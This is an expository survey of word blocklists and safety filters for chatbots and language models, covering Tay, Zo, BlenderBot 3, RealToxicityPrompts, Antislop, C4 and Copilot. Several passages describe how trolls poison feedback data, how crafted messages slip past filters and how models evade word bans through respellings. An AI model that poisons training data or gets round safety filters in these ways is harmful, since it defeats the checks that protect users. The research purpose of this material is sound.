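Schlesinger and two colleagues, including O'Hara of Microsoft Research, argued that blocklists make chatbots avoid race when they should be able to talk about it. Their main example is wordfilter, a free program that the bot developer Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots. It discards any tweet that contains a blocklist entry, even inside a longer word, so an entry for the slur "paki" also blocks "Pakistan". Kazemi knew this and said he was willing to lose a few such words in order to miss fewer slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues considered the loss too great, because a bot that can't say "Pakistan" leaves out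 a country and everyone with roots there.

They also argued that a word's meaning can depend on who says it. The writer Gloria Naylor described how the people in her grandmother's living room had taken a racial slur and turned it into a word for the varied and complex people they knew themselves to be. A blocklist treats their use of the word the same as a racist's.

A bot can also be offensive without using any word on a blocklist. In September 2017 the researchers talked to Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. Zo did not recognise the name, so they asked it to look the group up, and it returned to the subject a few turns later. When they asked what it thought, with a typing error in the question, it answered "Choctaw", the name of a Native American people from the south-east of the United States. Presumably the software had linked one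 indigenous name to another. No sensible blocklist would contain "Choctaw", and a ban on politics and religion would not have stopped the reply either.

Schlesinger and colleagues proposed training chatbots on conversations in which people discuss race in many different ways, and letting a bot hand over to a more specialised one when it can't handle a topic. They did not build or test either idea. Their evidence about Zo comes from their own chats with it, so it shows what could happen but not how often. Better training data would also not have protected a bot like Tay from users who set out to teach it slurs. Their criticism of avoidance still holds, because Zo's refusal to discuss religion helps Microsoft avoid a scandal but also shuts out users who only wanted to mention their own religion.

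### The self-feeding chatbot

Researchers kept trying to learn from users because conversations with them are plentiful and cheap. In Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, a team from Stanford and Facebook presented a "self-feeding chatbot", which collects its own training examples in four steps:

1. After each message from the user, a classifier estimates how satisfied the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
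2. If the estimate is above 0.5, the system saves the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point.
3. If the estimate is lower, the bot asks, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saves the answer as feedback.
4. From time to time, the researchers retrain the bot on both kinds of examples together with the original data.

The researchers also tried a list of phrases that people use when they are unhappy with a reply. The list had a precision of 91% but a recall of only 27%, because people complain in too many ways for a list to cover. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples reached 84% on both measures.

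Hancock and colleagues tested the bot by giving it 20 possible replies to a message and counting how often it picked the one a person had written. Trained on 20,000 examples of conversations between people, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples from chats with the bot and 60,000 pieces of feedback raised this to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as adding 60,000 chat examples, even though nearly half of the feedback could not have served as a reply word for word (one user wrote, "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is").

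Training the bot on its own replies made it worse. In the version with 20,000 original examples, adding about 33,000 of the bot's replies lowered the score from 30.3% to 19.3%. Using only replies that the classifier judged satisfactory helped a little, but the score still fell to 22.7%.

None of this tested the system against trolls. The users were paid crowdworkers who had no reason to sabotage the task, although some misunderstood it or gave poor answers. A troll could have exploited the satisfaction estimate, because a cheerful racist message looks like one from a happy user and would be saved as an example to imitate. The design had one strong protection, although the researchers don't present it as such. During the chats, users could influence which reply the bot picked, but it chose every reply from a fixed set of 127,712 sentences that people had written for the original dataset.

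### BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 had no such protection, because it generated its own sentences. Meta released it in August 2022 on a public website for adults in the United States, to collect conversations that later versions could learn from. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and store short notes about what a user had said. A smaller version had 3 billion weights.

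Rivas and colleagues describe Tay as retraining on each new conversation. Meta instead planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches, which would leave time to inspect the data and test a new version before releasing it. The first release was trained on feedback from crowdworkers, not the public. In an earlier experiment with its predecessor, BlenderBot 2, good-or-bad ratings raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 36.1%. When crowdworkers instead corrected the step that had gone wrong, for instance by supplying a better search query, the share rose to 42.0%.

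A classifier judged whether each finished reply was safe in the context of the conversation, and a keyword list caught some unsafe replies that the classifier missed. If either flagged a reply, the bot changed the subject. The same checks ran on users' messages, and the bot had prepared answers for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and Covid. Meta had trained BlenderBot 2 to avoid unsafe replies on its own, but Meta's tests suggested that a separate classifier was safer and kept the conversation just as engaging.

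When the large model ran without those filters, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to harmless messages and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to trick it. Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that some users still got past the filters after the launch.

Users could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason. They marked about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. But they rated only about 7% of its messages, so the true number may have been higher. The ratings were also unreliable. Crowdworkers who reviewed rated messages from the smaller model agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

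The users behaved far worse than the bot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be bad and 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Someone who had sent one unsafe message was more likely than others to send another. A model that imitated its users indiscriminately would have learned from a great deal of abuse, but much of it came from people whose other messages could identify them as abusive.

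### Finding the bad teachers

Ju, Xu and colleagues tried to use this pattern in the companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, rather than retraining a chatbot. The labels came from simulated users, some of whom lied.

Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main experiment, half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to its accuracy on safe and unsafe ones, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

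In all but one of the filtering methods, the researchers first divide the data into parts, train a classifier on every part except one and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. If the prediction disagrees with the user's label, the example is suspect. The simplest method removes each suspect example. Another counts the disagreements for each user and removes all examples from users with too many. A combined method removes the worst users entirely and then removes suspect examples from the rest.

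The subtlest method, Soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), gives each example a trust score:

score = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*.

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other examples, and α sets how much weight each gets. The method removes examples that score below a threshold, so a label is more likely to be kept if the classifier tends to agree with the user's other labels. Suppose a user labels a message "safe", the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4, and α and the threshold are both 0.5. If *g* is 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the method keeps the example. If *g* is 0.2, the score is 0.30 and the method removes it.

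Ju and colleagues tried other kinds of trolls. "Safe trolls" mark everything as safe, and "lazy trolls" often label at random. "Gaslight trolls" send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe. The last row of the table shows the results if someone could identify and remove every troll example.

| Error rate of the classifier | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
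|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method did best against standard trolls, cutting the error rate from 31% to 12%. Ju and colleagues conclude that judging users as well as single examples helps, but the gain came from using both kinds of evidence. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples (23% against 19%), because even a troll labels some messages correctly and those are worth keeping. Against standard trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the troll examples, but it was also wasteful, since only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

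These methods all made things worse against gaslight trolls. They rely on a classifier trained on the same polluted data, and in this case nobody had correctly labelled any of the hard-to-recognise unsafe messages. The classifier could not learn that these messages were unsafe, so it could not identify the users who sent them.

This failure matters because ordinary conversation resembles the gaslight case. People who typed abuse at Tay did not label it as abuse, and a system that imitates its users treats everything they type as acceptable. But most of Tay's trolls were much cruder than the simulated ones, and a classifier trained beforehand on reliable data could have recognised many of their messages.

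Ju and colleagues used such a classifier in their test on real data, which consisted of 527 messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was bad. The researchers identified bad messages better when they combined a message's safety score with the average score of the user's other messages than when they used the message's score alone. Shuster and colleagues planned to filter BlenderBot's future training data in this way.

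Judging users by their record doesn't work when they have none. If 1,000 people from a message board each send one message from a new account, *g* has nothing to average. The method also depends on helpers outweighing trolls. When half of all labels were wrong, the unfiltered classifier did no better than chance, and a classifier in that state can't tell which users to trust. Ju and colleagues tested only one round of training and left open whether mistakes would accumulate or be corrected over many rounds. Any company that regularly retrains a model on its users' reactions faces the same question.

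## Banning words while text is being generated, 2019 to 2025

BlenderBot 3's filters checked each reply once it was finished. Software that runs a language model can also block a word while the model is still generating the sentence. This became practical for ordinary developers with models they could run themselves, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### How a ban changes the probabilities

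The scores that a language model computes for the possible next tokens are called logits. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To ban a token, the software sets its logit to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the token's probability is zero, and the probabilities of the other tokens grow until they add up to one again.

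Suppose a shop's AI assistant has written "Your parcel is" and the next token is "late" with a probability of 0.5, "lost" with 0.3 or "here" with 0.2. If the shop bans "lost", the other two probabilities add up to 0.7. Dividing each by 0.7 raises "late" to about 0.71 and "here" to about 0.29, so "late" is still two and a half times as likely as "here".

A ban does the most damage where the banned word is the natural one, because it raises the probability of every other token by the same factor, whether or not that token is a synonym. If "lost" had started with a probability of 0.99, the ban would have multiplied the probabilities of all the other tokens by 100, and the software would have had to pick one that was very unlikely before the ban.

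A ban leaves the model's weights unchanged, so in the example the original logits would still give "lost" a probability of 0.3, and the word would come back as soon as someone removed the ban. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them, calls the program that changes the logits a logits processor. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, its software can return both the original and the processed logits. An engineer who records the original logits can see whether a banned word is becoming more likely, even though it never appears.

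### Why words and tokens do not match

The same word, with the same capitals and spacing, can be made up of different tokens. A vocabulary that has one token for "snails" will usually also have shorter tokens that spell it, such as "sn" and "ails". The program that converts text into tokens always splits a word the same way, but a model generates one token at a time and can produce the word from a different set of tokens. It rarely does, because it was trained on text split the standard way, but banning the standard token makes the other splits more likely.

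A ban can also block words that the developer didn't mean to ban. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as two tokens, "cat" and "atonic". A developer who bans the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it.

To avoid this, the software has to check what the model has already written. Hugging Face's bad-words processor does so in four steps:

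1. Before the model starts, convert each blocklist entry into a list of token numbers.
2. If an entry is a single token, ban that token at every step.
3. If an entry has several tokens, compare all but its last token with the tokens the model has just produced.
4. If they match, ban the entry's last token for this step only.

If "catatonic" is on the list, the model can still write "cat". The processor bans "atonic" only when "cat" is the latest token, so "catalogue" remains possible. vLLM's bad-words function also takes the earlier tokens as input. In the older version shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.generation_utils*, the function that takes the bad-words list also handles other adjustments to the scores, such as a repetition penalty.

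Two problems remain. If "cat" itself is on the list and is a single token, step 2 still blocks "catatonic". The processor can also ban the end of a longer word after the model has written the beginning. A model that has written "The patient lay cat" may then have no good way to finish the word.

Even when a filter matches words correctly, it blocks only the forms on its list. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by Jon and colleagues, which found that models could get around a ban by slightly changing the spelling or using a closely related form of the word.

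### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested how much a word filter reduces abusive output. They collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt.

They measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. To cover the whole range, they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. About 22,000 of the resulting prompts scored at least 0.5 and were counted as toxic.

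The smallest version of GPT-2 continued each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. The researchers calculated how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. This measure is strict, because a model with a 3% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce at least one toxic continuation per prompt about 53% of the time.

For the word filter, they used a public list of profanity and slurs and banned any token that would complete a listed word. They compared it with four other methods:

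- further training on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores
- further training on documents labelled "toxic" or "nontoxic", followed by a request for "nontoxic" text
- raising the logits of tokens that are typical of non-toxic text
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal calculations while it writes, without changing its weights

| At least one toxic continuation | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
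|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without changes | 88% | 48% |
| Training with labels | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Raised logits | 80% | 39% |
| Training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The word filter helped only a little, because text can be offensive without any listed word, as Zo's "Choctaw" was. Perspective API relies too heavily on swear words, according to research that Gehman and colleagues cite, so its scores should, if anything, have favoured the filter. The tool also tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgments on only 80% of a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

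PPLM's lead over training on non-toxic text is less certain than it looks in the table. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so the researchers ran it on only 10,000 prompts and generated 10 continuations for each instead of 25. With fewer tries, a method is less likely to produce toxic text at least once. The hypothetical model with a 3% chance per try would do so 26% of the time with 10 tries and 53% with 25. PPLM also ran on a larger version of GPT-2 than the one trained on non-toxic text.

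Training on cleaner text also failed to remove what GPT-2 had learned earlier. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text or that such text is harder to unlearn. For 327 prompts, every model and method they tried produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the percentages don't describe current assistants. The GPT-2 version in the main experiments had 124 million weights and continued whatever text it received, and nobody had trained it to decline a request.

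### Word lists in "Recipes for Safety"

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* for the first BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion weights. BlenderBot wrote its replies by beam search, which extends several partial replies at once (ten in this case) and keeps the most probable ones. The researchers blocked any continuation that would contain an entry from a word list.

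Researchers gave a chatbot 2,000 conversations from Reddit to continue. Without a ban, 1.7% of its replies contained a word from a standard list of offensive words, and a safety classifier flagged 10.0%. Banning the words in one list eliminated replies containing offensive words from the standard list, but the classifier still flagged 9.1% of replies. With another list, from Carnegie Mellon University, it flagged 7.9%. The replies were about as similar to human ones as without a ban.

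The ban did little harm to the conversation but removed at most about a fifth of the replies that the classifier flagged. Xu and colleagues concluded that the bot was producing unsafe replies made up entirely of safe words, and dropped the method. They had also expected the lists to block some harmless uses of words, as blocklists in real products often do.

Training reduced the flagged replies much further, but it often made the bot change the subject, whereas a word ban still lets it answer the question. The researchers took the training examples that a classifier had labeled unsafe and replaced the replies with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. After training on these examples, the bot produced a flagged reply in only 0.9% of the Reddit conversations, but it changed the subject in 66.1% of them. In a set of politer conversations, it changed the subject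 in only 0.2%.

### Antislop: going back and trying again

Paech and colleagues used bans to make language models write less repetitively. To find overused words and phrases, which they call "slop", they had a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and divided each word or phrase's frequency in that fiction by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in the human text. Ratios become this large when people hardly ever use the word. The overused words differ between families of models, so a blocklist for one may not suit another.

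Their Antislop Sampler waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared and then takes it back:

1. After each new token, the software searches the text for listed phrases.
2. If it finds one, it returns to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.
4. It picks again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely, and the model continues from there.

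This solves the problem of half-finished words, because the software can replace "cat" as well as "atonic". The sampler also checks that a listed word stands alone, so an entry for "cat" doesn't block "cation". The same rule in Kazemi's wordfilter would have let Twitter bots post the word "Pakistan".

At strengths below 1, the sampler can let a listed word through when no alternative is likely enough. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an essay on tapestry weaving. The model has written "The art of", and the next word is "Tapestry" with a probability of 0.99 or "Mural" with a probability of 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the sampler is set to ignore any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one. It therefore picks "Tapestry" again and no longer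 blocks it at that position. In tests with *s* at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

At full strength, the backtracking method removed every listed phrase, even with 8,000 on the list. GPT-5 graded writing quality from 0 to 100, and the score was slightly above the original model's 67.8. With a simple token ban on the same 8,000 entries, quality fell to 28, and the text was full of repetition and spelling mistakes. But this ban blocked the first token of every phrase, which is much cruder than what Hugging Face's processor does, so the comparison doesn't show how much better backtracking is than proper multi-token matching.

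The sampler can also block patterns. Paech and colleagues wrote search rules for sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" and reduced their frequency in another model's stories to zero. A list of fixed phrases could not have done this, because X and Y can be anything.

All this rewriting slows the server. A blocklist of 1,000 entries cut the number of tokens it could produce per second by 69%, and one of 8,000 by 96%. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few developers need such long lists. Their software also checked the text in chunks, which wasted work that a better version could avoid.

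### Training the preference away

For developers who can't accept the delay, Paech and colleagues offer a method that changes the weights, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the next token would start the name "Elara", the example contains the text so far, the rejected token and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a total penalty:

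*L* = *L*(preference) + λ₁*L*(target) + λ₂*L*(other).

For each alternative, the preference part is based on ln(1 + exp(*m* − Δ)), where Δ is the alternative's logit minus the rejected token's logit. The penalty is large while the rejected token is ahead. Once an alternative leads by the margin *m*, the method stops pushing it further. The default margin of 2 makes the alternative exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. The other two parts keep the model close to its original behaviour. One penalises changes in the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives only when they exceed a small allowance, and the other penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens.

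When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the margin, the quality score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the model began to repeat single words. Quality was fine when they held the logits of the rejected and alternative tokens much more tightly to their original values, but only 56% of the listed phrases disappeared.

The paper compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Claude Sonnet 4, another AI model, graded the long stories.

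| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in listed phrases | Quality of short texts | Quality of long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 entries | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 8,000 entries | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 entries | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 entries | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO clearly did better than DPO, but between 8% and 17% of the listed phrases remained in Gemma's stories, so it is not a ban. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, was more easily damaged by the training, so the researchers changed only its output layer and removed just 66% of the phrases. FTPO also produces new weights, so a company would have to test the model again before release.

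Suppressing one set of phrases can also lead the model to overuse others, as when the shop assistant switched from "snails" to "slugs". The software therefore has the model write a second set of stories with the ban in place, counts the phrases again and adds any newly overused ones to the list.

The evidence on quality comes from AI judges, and Paech and colleagues would like human readers to repeat the evaluation. They worked on fiction and left toxic text to future research. Their results may not apply to toxic text, because a cliché usually has many harmless replacements, while a model blocked from producing one insult may produce another.

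### Bans, output checks and instructions

A check on finished text can take the whole reply into account. In one test conversation that Xu and colleagues published, a person wrote that they went to the park to see if they could take people's belongings, and BlenderBot answered that it sounded like a lot of fun. None of those words belongs on a blocklist, but a classifier that sees both messages can recognise the problem. With the classifier in place, the bot suggested another topic.

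Xu and colleagues tested such checks on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Human judges found 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable when it had no safety measures. That share rose to 87.2% with a classifier that checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and to 94.4% with one that had also learned from similar attempts to provoke bots. Training the bot to change the subject, without a classifier, raised the share only to between 68% and 78%, depending on the version. The test did not include the word lists, but their weak results with the Reddit conversations make it unlikely that they would have done nearly as well as the classifiers.

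The better classifier rarely interfered with normal conversations, where the bot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies. But a separate classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave out either the classifier or a word ban, since neither is part of the weights.

Output checks are harder to use when an assistant displays its reply word by word. With a blocklist of short phrases, the software can hold back the last few words until they can no longer be part of a listed phrase. If a classifier needs the whole reply, either the user has to wait or the company has to withdraw text that the user has already read. Antislop similarly can't go back over words already on the screen. A ban on single tokens avoids the problem because the word never appears.

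The easiest way to ban a word is to give the model a written instruction, such as "Do not use the word 'tapestry'". This needs no access to logits, which is an advantage with hosted models. Antislop's faster version works only with services that report token probabilities, and most services on OpenRouter did not. A model can also apply an instruction to plurals, misspellings and synonyms that nobody thought to list.

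But a model may still use a word it has been instructed to avoid. An instruction is more text for the model to process, so it can make the word less likely but can't set its probability to zero. It may even make the word more likely, because it adds the word to the model's input. Paech and colleagues mention this risk and cite earlier research on it, but they did not test instructions. OpenAI nevertheless used an instruction to curb its models' use of creature words.

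Instructions, bans and searches of the finished text work better together. If an instruction has already made a word unlikely, a ban will seldom force the model into a poor alternative. A search can then catch the word if the model has spelled it with tokens that the ban did not cover.

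## Word lists in products and in law, and their errors, 2017 to 2026

Instructions, bans and searches all depend on someone listing the right words. The experiments with GPT-2 and BlenderBot showed how much abuse a list misses. Other researchers have counted how much harmless text a list catches, and in several cases most of the matches were harmless.

### Tweets with listed words

Hatebase was a public database of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing Hatebase terms and paid crowdworkers to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers read each tweet, and their instructions warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet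 hate speech.

A majority of readers labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, while a majority labeled 76% merely offensive and 16.6% neither. Readers unanimously labeled just 1.3% hate speech.

A filter that blocked every tweet with a Hatebase term would therefore have a precision of about 5% if it was meant to stop hate speech, and about 81% if it was meant to stop anything offensive. A company has to decide what it wants to block before it can judge how good its list is.

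The sample can't be used to measure recall, because every tweet in it contained a listed term. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of the field, points out that lists miss hate speech that contains no slur. It also argues in their favour that a list can be precise if it isn't too broad, and that anyone can see why it flagged a text, which matters in places such as the EU, where hate speech can lead to punishment. Davidson and colleagues likewise advised anyone who had to use a list to choose a short, precise one, and published a cut-down version of Hatebase.

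### The blocklist behind C4

When a developer filters training data with a word list, the model is not trained on the text that was removed. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train T5 and other language models. Its makers removed every page containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete, where a false match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

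*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that went through every step except the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word can get a page removed and a long page has more chances to contain one.

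The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, most of the removed pages were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

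The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates which variety of American English a text is written in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets and may use some of the blocklisted words to identify a dialect, in which case part of the gap arises because the same words affected both how a page was classified and whether it was removed.

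After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist, so the list worsened an existing shortage. The researchers advised against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. They expected models trained on data filtered this way to do worse on text by and about minorities, but did not train any models to check.

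### A list of 6,178 biology terms

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train language models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, and they used a blocklist to keep that knowledge out. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as related to this biology, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The researchers kept a term only if sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and a document matched if it contained at least two of them.

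Even so, the list included common biology terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On a test set based mainly on scientific papers, it had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the researchers added ordinary web documents, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%.

The 98% recall figure applies only to scientific papers and to versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The researchers had labels only for web documents that the list had already flagged, so they could not use the larger test set to find any that the list had missed.

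The 44% also depends on how many papers and web documents the researchers put into the test. Llama labeled the web documents, and it classified only about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged ones, or 11%, as containing sensitive knowledge. The 11% is probably a better estimate of the list's precision on the open web. The list matched 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, and if only 11% of those matches contained sensitive knowledge, about 30 million were harmless.

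The researchers nevertheless found little damage from these false matches. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on questions about sensitive biology. In one test, they gave the model four possible answers to choose from. In the other, they left the options out of the question and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both. In the last row of the table, a trained classifier decided which of the documents flagged by the list to remove.

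| Filter on training data | Sensitive biology, options shown | Sensitive biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The general knowledge score fell by only half a point with the blocklist alone. The model with the additional classifier scored higher than the unfiltered one, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise. But the general tests contain few questions about virology, so they could easily miss a gap in the model's knowledge of harmless virology.

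This filter changed what the model learned, unlike a filter on finished replies. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on sensitive text, far more than models the researchers had made safe after training. But the filtered models could still use sensitive information in the prompt, so filtering training data does not protect a model that can search the web.

### Where the errors come from

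Many false matches come from words with more than one meaning. Hatebase contained "charlie" and "bird", which people on Twitter hardly ever used hatefully. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that it also contained "India". The paper describes a system that looks for new hate terms by finding words that people use in similar ways to known ones. If its developers had left "India" on their starting list, the system would also have flagged other countries.

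Other false matches occur when a listed term appears inside a longer word. Kazemi's wordfilter, which blocked "Pakistan", also blocks "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe, according to *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024). A filter that matches only whole words, like the Antislop Sampler, avoids this but needs plurals and compounds listed separately.

A word list also doesn't account for who is speaking or why. Davidson and colleagues found tweets that quoted rap lyrics, and one that used the name of the Washington Redskins, a football team, to complain that the name was racist. Some words on the list were part of everyday speech for the people who used them. The human readers made similar mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some had skimmed the tweets and reacted to single words, for instance by labelling a tweet hateful because it applied a sexist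 insult to curiosity.

A list also becomes outdated as language changes, unless someone maintains it. The 2021 overview described Hatebase as continuously maintained, with terms in 95 languages, but Veale reports that it was retired by 2022. Slurs invented since then are missing from it, so its recall will fall. A company cannot detect this decline from the number of matches alone, because a falling count could also mean that users have become more polite.

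Word filters miss offensive text that contains no listed term, and people can express almost any meaning without using one. Wordfilter deliberately leaves out ordinary swear words because Kazemi wanted to prevent hate speech, not vulgarity. It therefore lets through a sentence that applies a swear word to an entire ethnic group. Another of Kazemi's bots swapped names between newspaper headlines. It used only words that a newspaper had printed, but putting a man's name into a headline about a woman's dress could produce an unintended joke about transgender people. Kazemi then allowed swaps only between people of the same gender.

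Adding more words to a list to reduce misses can also block harmless words, as Coca-Cola's experience suggests. In 2016, a year after its account had tweeted passages from *Mein Kampf*, the company invited people to add captions to animated pictures and used a long blocklist to check them. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it blocked words including "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Veale concludes that short lists do little and long ones block too much, which is true of lists that treat every match alike. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring two matches. Hatebase recorded where each term was used and how severe it was, so a developer could choose terms for a particular region.

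### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a hidden blocklist in GitHub Copilot. NYU's *Banned* gives its length as 1,170 words. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that software can compare with the hash of a new word but can't easily turn back into text. Copilot checked both the programmer's input and its own suggestions against the list.

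Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words". He thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment, not to protect users from offensive text, and guessed that nobody wanted to be the subject of the next viral story about an AI system gone wrong.

A word that seems political in conversation can be a routine label in code. In an undated GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. Another objected that the behaviour was undocumented. The users blamed a list of banned words, which would fit Dolan-Gavitt's finding. Their complaints don't show how common the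 problem was.

Companies have a reason to keep such lists secret, because people can avoid a listed word once they know it. But secrecy makes errors harder to report. A programmer who gets no suggestion can't tell whether Copilot has nothing to offer, has crashed or has found a banned word.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and users had to open a new chat to continue. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, listed five more such names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

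The names still worked in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. This strongly suggests that the block was in the software around the consumer product and that the model itself could write the names.

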